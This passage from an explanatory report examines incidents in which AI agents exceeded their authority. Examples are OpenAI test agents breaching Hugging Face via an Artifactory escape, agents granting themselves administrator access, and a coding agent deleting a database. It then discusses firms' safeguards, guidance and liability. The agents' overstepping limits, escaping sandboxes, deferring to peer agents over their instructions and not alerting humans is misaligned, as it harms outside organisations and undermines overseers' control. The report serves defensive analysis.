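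The agents were wrong about OpenAI's version of the scorer, which didn't check how they had obtained the flag. They could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

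METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but its investigators had only six days at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 very long records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on. METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR said the redactions it left unexplained were unimportant to its conclusions.

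### Who found out and who took responsibility

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and informed law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in its investigation.

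OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It discovered its role because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, setting off an alert on 19 July. The following day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This was nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory.

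OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack and that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner based on some early signals. It called the incident a "warning shot". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI did not name a person responsible for the agents in either of its accounts.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had also breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself on 30 July, but the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones at least three months later.

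### How close this came to Clinton's scenario

Clinton imagined an agent that hacks its company's continuous integration system while completing a task. Agents did something very similar in the Hugging Face attack on 13 July, when they used a stolen key to change a private code repository and start its continuous integration process. The change never reached Hugging Face's live software. As in Clinton's example, the agents were working on an assigned task, and nobody had told them to do this.

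METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their task, even though many of them wrote that they had no permission to do so. These findings support Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made soon after the attack, that the AI was "just completing a task", but not its suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking.

Clinton described one agent that had run for a couple of weeks, whereas the agents in this attack worked together and broke into another company within days. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A firm with several AI employees could have the same problem if each treats a message from another as permission.

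Clinton's question about responsibility is easy to answer for the company, since OpenAI ran the agents, but much harder for individuals. One agent found the credentials, others found the flaws, and hundreds more used them. One employee advised on 27 June that the test could continue, and another approved the restart on 7 July, apparently without knowing all that their colleagues had seen. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

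### What would be different in an office

The Hugging Face case is a poor guide to ordinary office work for several reasons. The agents' task was to hack, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that are in place for customers. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, with budgets that let some run for days. AISI's July incident also involved a hacking task and weakened safeguards. Anthropic's breaches came from misconfigured tests.

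OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products can reduce attacks on outside systems in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also says an AI reviewer available to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own tests, which it designed after it knew what had gone wrong.

Some earlier warning signs came from tasks much closer to office work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to break out through Artifactory, but failed. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website had no such setting. It gave itself administrator access to the computer and used that to change the time. The training process rewarded it for succeeding,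 which can make similar behaviour more likely.

A payables agent that cannot find a delivery record faces a similar obstacle. It would probably be a less capable hacker than OpenAI's research model, and it would have more safeguards. But a firm wants an AI employee to keep working on a hard problem without asking for help at every step, and OpenAI found that persistence made overreach more likely. Agents that spent longer reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

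Agents in the business cases also met obstacles. The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to fix mismatched credentials. Replit's agent and the one running on Opus 5 had direct access to live data, and OpenAI's agents could use Artifactory to reach systems that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. In each case, the agent had more access than its instructions or assigned task allowed it to use. Crane made the same point about PocketOS when he wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

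People noticed the deleted databases quickly because the applications stopped working or the agent reported the loss. The intrusions took longer to trace. A false entry in the accounts would not cause an outage, so a firm might not notice it until an audit.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports rarely include the number of agents that did similar work without causing harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be 1.9% of 10,000 deployments, but about 0.002% of ten million. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in finding many cases.

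Even when the number of agents is roughly known, the rate depends on which ones are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. The lower figure includes agents that never found the board, many of which may have had tasks they could solve. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting how often an accounts payable agent will exceed its authority.

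Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. PocketOS's loss became public because its founder wrote about it, but many companies would prefer to keep such incidents from their customers. OpenAI's attack became public because the victim announced a breach, and OpenAI discovered some of the earlier misbehaviour only when it searched old training records. Cyera's 188 cases would imply a total of about 1,900 if one case in ten becomes public, or about 19,000 if one in a hundred does.

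The cases that become public are probably not typical either. A deleted database is more newsworthy than a wrongly coded invoice, and the first account often comes from someone with a reason to blame the software. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether its training had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The published accounts of the PocketOS case come mainly from Crane's posts and the agent's explanation, and they differ on how the agent got the key.

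## Which safeguards firms use and how well they work

In most of the known incidents, an agent could reach more than it had permission to use. Firms can narrow that gap with safeguards they already apply to people and ordinary software. The evidence that these safeguards work on AI agents comes mainly from incidents where they were missing, and it is strongest for limits on what an agent's account can do. Human approval also helps, but people have time to check only a small share of an agent's actions.

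### Finding the agents and giving them owners

A firm can't restrict or switch off an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory of its agents, their accounts and their purposes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing this list with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* describes a case in which an employee gave a research agent their own login. The agent copied the organisation's entire OneDrive file store to a cloud storage account. Nobody disabled the login when the employee left, so the agent kept running until security tools detected the volume of automated requests. The story comes from an executive at Mimecast, a security company, and doesn't name the organisation, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it does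 show that an inventory can miss an agent that uses a person's login, because the agent has no account of its own to list.

Each agent also needs a named owner. Agents often have no leaving date, as McNeely notes, so the firm can set an agent's access to expire unless the owner renews it, perhaps every three months. Naming an owner achieves little if that person lacks the information to act, as OpenAI's leaders did when they let the tests resume in July.

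### Separate accounts and short-lived permissions

Giving each agent its own account avoids the problems of a borrowed login. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent that does a job for the business should act under its own identity. If it does a task for one person, he says, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The same separation protects suppliers' bank details from a payables agent that has been misled.

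Short-lived permissions limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. They would have given only partial protection against the Drift thefts, because some of the stolen tokens could renew the program's access. Thakker calls such a token "a long-lived secret by another name" when it is stored beside the agent. Even a token that expires after 15 minutes can last too long if the agent works fast. An agent that releases one payment every three seconds could make 300 payments in that time.

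Permissions therefore also need to be narrow. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that lets software request more specific permissions than an ordinary token carries. For example, a token could cover a single payment of $3,200 to one supplier. The accounting system should also check the permission for every action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that relies on the permissions it received when it started. Because nothing checks them again, an attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts.

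Some firms keep credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, software that adds the credential to each request as it goes out. An attacker cannot trick an agent into revealing a credential it never sees. But Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. None of these measures stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

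### Isolation from live systems

Isolation could have prevented the worst of the database losses. If PocketOS had kept its backups under a different credential, the agent could not have deleted them with the token it used to delete the live data. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged firms in August 2026 to run agents in sandboxes.

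A sandbox also needs controls on outbound connections. US agencies recommend letting agents contact only approved network addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. OpenAI's agents did this when they reached the internet through Artifactory.

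In AISI's July test, agents overreached without escaping. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes this to the gap between what the agents could do and what AISI meant to authorise. Office agents present the same difficulty. A payables agent, for example, can't do its job on a test copy of the ledger. The firm can test each new version on a copy, keep backups where the agent can't reach them and restrict the agent's connections, but the agent could still make a false entry in the live accounts.

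### How much a person can approve

If a payables agent takes 500 actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. Someone who did nothing else for seven hours could check 210. If the firm sends only 5% for approval, the reviewer has 25 actions to check, which takes 50 minutes.

That 5% has to include the dangerous actions. If the firm chooses at random, a fraudulent change of bank details has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the firm sends for approval, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer recognises. Approval then stops this share of all harmful actions:

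*s* × *d*

If the firm's rules send 90% of harmful actions to a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, approval stops 72% of all harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 90%.

Changes of bank details are easy to select for approval because they are rare and software can identify every one. A duplicate invoice with a new number is much harder to pick out. The Australian Signals Directorate says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that accepted a false invoice would also decide whether anyone should check it.

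Having people approve every small step an agent takes quickly becomes impractical. BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. The commands came from about 132,000 requests, or roughly ten commands per request. At two minutes each, checking the commands would take about 42,700 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for 267 people. Checking only the requests at the same pace would take 28 people, but these reviewers would not see how the agents carried out the requests.

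Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them, can lower *d* further. NIST's warning about this is based on attacks that send someone repeated login prompts until they accept one, and it includes no measurements for agents. Uber described such an attack in September 2022. An intruder, probably using a contractor's stolen password, kept trying to log in until the contractor approved a request. The case shows that people can give in to repeated prompts, but not how many approvals a finance manager can handle well in a day.

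The agent's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. According to Auth0, an identity company, agents' persuasive manner can lead people into unsafe actions, a risk listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. For a change to a supplier's bank details, a better approval screen would take the old and new details directly from the supplier's record and show who requested the change.

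At a conference in October 2026, US officials disagreed about human approval of AI agents' actions. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that an official from Customs and Border Protection wanted a person always involved, while one from the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff to do this at every step. The time required supports the second view for routine actions, but a firm can spare 50 minutes a day to approve the few actions it can't reverse.

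### Logs and a tested way to stop the agent

A useful log separates the agent's actions from the person's and also records actions that the system refused. Hugging Face relied on such records to reconstruct the July attack. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

Logs do little to prevent losses unless someone reads them in time. The agency also warns that agents' logs can be very long and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find.

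To stop an agent, a firm has to close the program, disable the agent's account, cancel its tokens, and find any scheduled tasks or secondary agents that could continue the work. Rebuilding Artifactory stopped OpenAI's agents for only a few days.

Keys for outside services are especially easy to overlook. Lebanon24 describes an October 2026 leak at OpenCode, a coding-agent service, that exposed some users' keys for AI providers such as Anthropic and Google. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak. BeyondTrust suggests that firms judge their readiness by how fast they can identify every credential an agent can use.

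The US agencies recommend practising the response. A drill for a payables agent could measure how long the agent can keep acting after an alert. Staff must also be able to do the agent's work while it is off, or the finance manager will hesitate to stop it.

### How many firms have these safeguards

Surveys suggest that most firms are poorly prepared, but the figures are hard to interpret. McNeely, whose company sells identity security, cites a 2025 report in which only 16% of organisations treated AI as its own class of identity with dedicated policies. He doesn't name the report's sponsor or describe its sample.

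The consultancy Deloitte is a somewhat more independent source, though it sells advice on managing such systems. McNeely says Deloitte found that nearly three in four companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while one in five had a mature way to govern them. According to Cybercraft, a company blog, Deloitte's 2026 figures for Australia show that 69% of organisations used agents, and 22% of those (about 15% of all organisations) said their governance could keep pace. Neither account gives the sample size, and firms can define good governance very differently.

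A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one incident involving an agent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* says the incidents led to exposed data, disruption and financial losses, but does not give the survey's sponsor or sample size. If the figure is roughly right, Cyera's 188 known cases of damage without an attacker are a small part of the total. None of these surveys shows how many firms have practised suspending an agent, or whether firms with better safeguards lose less.

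### What official guidance recommends

Security bodies have published a lot of guidance for agents since late 2025. Some of the US titles use the term "super intelligence" for AI. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use this term.

| Guidance | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | 9 December 2025 | Peer-reviewed list of risks |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from agencies in five countries | 1 May 2026 | Joint government advice |
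| UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on agents | Reported 20 August 2026 | National advice |
| Ten incident practices from NIST and two US security agencies | 16 October 2026 | Voluntary, mainly for organisations that train or test agents |
| NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | 27 October 2026 | Starting blueprint, with a practice guide to follow |

All five favour giving agents narrow access. OWASP adds a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. Under NIST's tenets, each agent has its own identity, which the firm can trace to whoever launched it. The tenets also call for temporary access, human involvement in higher-stakes actions, and records that the agent cannot alter. NIST says current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, according to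 Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

The guidance differs more on whether to use agents for important work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out putting an AI employee in charge of accounts payable. NIST, by contrast, aims to help organisations adopt agents faster and with confidence.

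The October practices also separate an agent's own misconduct from attacks on it. They define a "control incident" as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so a theft through prompt injection falls outside the definition. A BeyondTrust expert cited by Lebanon24 objects that investigators often don't know the cause when an incident begins. A firm would have to suspend a payables agent whether the agent or an attacker caused the incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

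### Who is responsible for the damage

Clinton left open who would be responsible for an AI employee's actions. If the agent harms someone outside the firm, the firm that deployed it will usually be the first to face a claim, because an agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, if a firm must answer for its chatbot's advice, it seems reasonable that it must also answer for a payment its AI agent makes from the firm's account.

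Some laws also make it harder for firms to disclaim responsibility for what their AI does. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form contracts that no person has reviewed, so a firm may have to honour an order that its agent placed.

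Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. The main US hacking law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and in Clinton's example nobody at the firm intended the break-in.

The voluntary guidance may also affect how courts judge a firm's precautions. IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, expects the guidance to become the standard of reasonable care. The consultancy benefits if firms believe this, and courts need not agree. But a firm that ignored well-known advice to limit an agent's access would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

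The deploying firm may try to recover its loss from the vendor, but how much it can recover depends mostly on the contract. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. If the payables agent costs $12,000 a year, the firm would have to bear at least $68,000 of an $80,000 theft under such a limit. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover defective software. They compensate only individuals, for harm such as injury or lost personal data, so they would not help a firm that paid a fraudster.

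The supervising employee is unlikely to pay for an ordinary mistake, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work. The employee may still face discipline. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that firms define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. Firms should do this before they deploy an agent, and a manager who accepts responsibility for an agent should have the power to restrict or stop it.

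Insurance may not cover the loss. *Apache v. Great American* (2016) involved a fraud much like the false invoice. Criminals posing as a supplier asked the oil company Apache to send payments to a new bank account. An employee phoned to check, but used the number on the criminals' letter. A US appeals court held that Apache's computer fraud insurance did not apply, because the criminals' email was only incidental to payments that Apache had authorised.

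Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), where a manufacturer had sent about $834,000 to a criminal posing as its supplier. The two cases involved different policy wording and state law, and in both cases people made the payments. A payment made by an agent following hidden text in an invoice looks more like computer fraud, but an insurer could still argue that the firm authorised the agent to pay.

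Insurers are also adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a firm worried about stolen payments should also ask its insurer in writing whether its crime and cyber policies cover a payment that an authorised agent made because of a false document.
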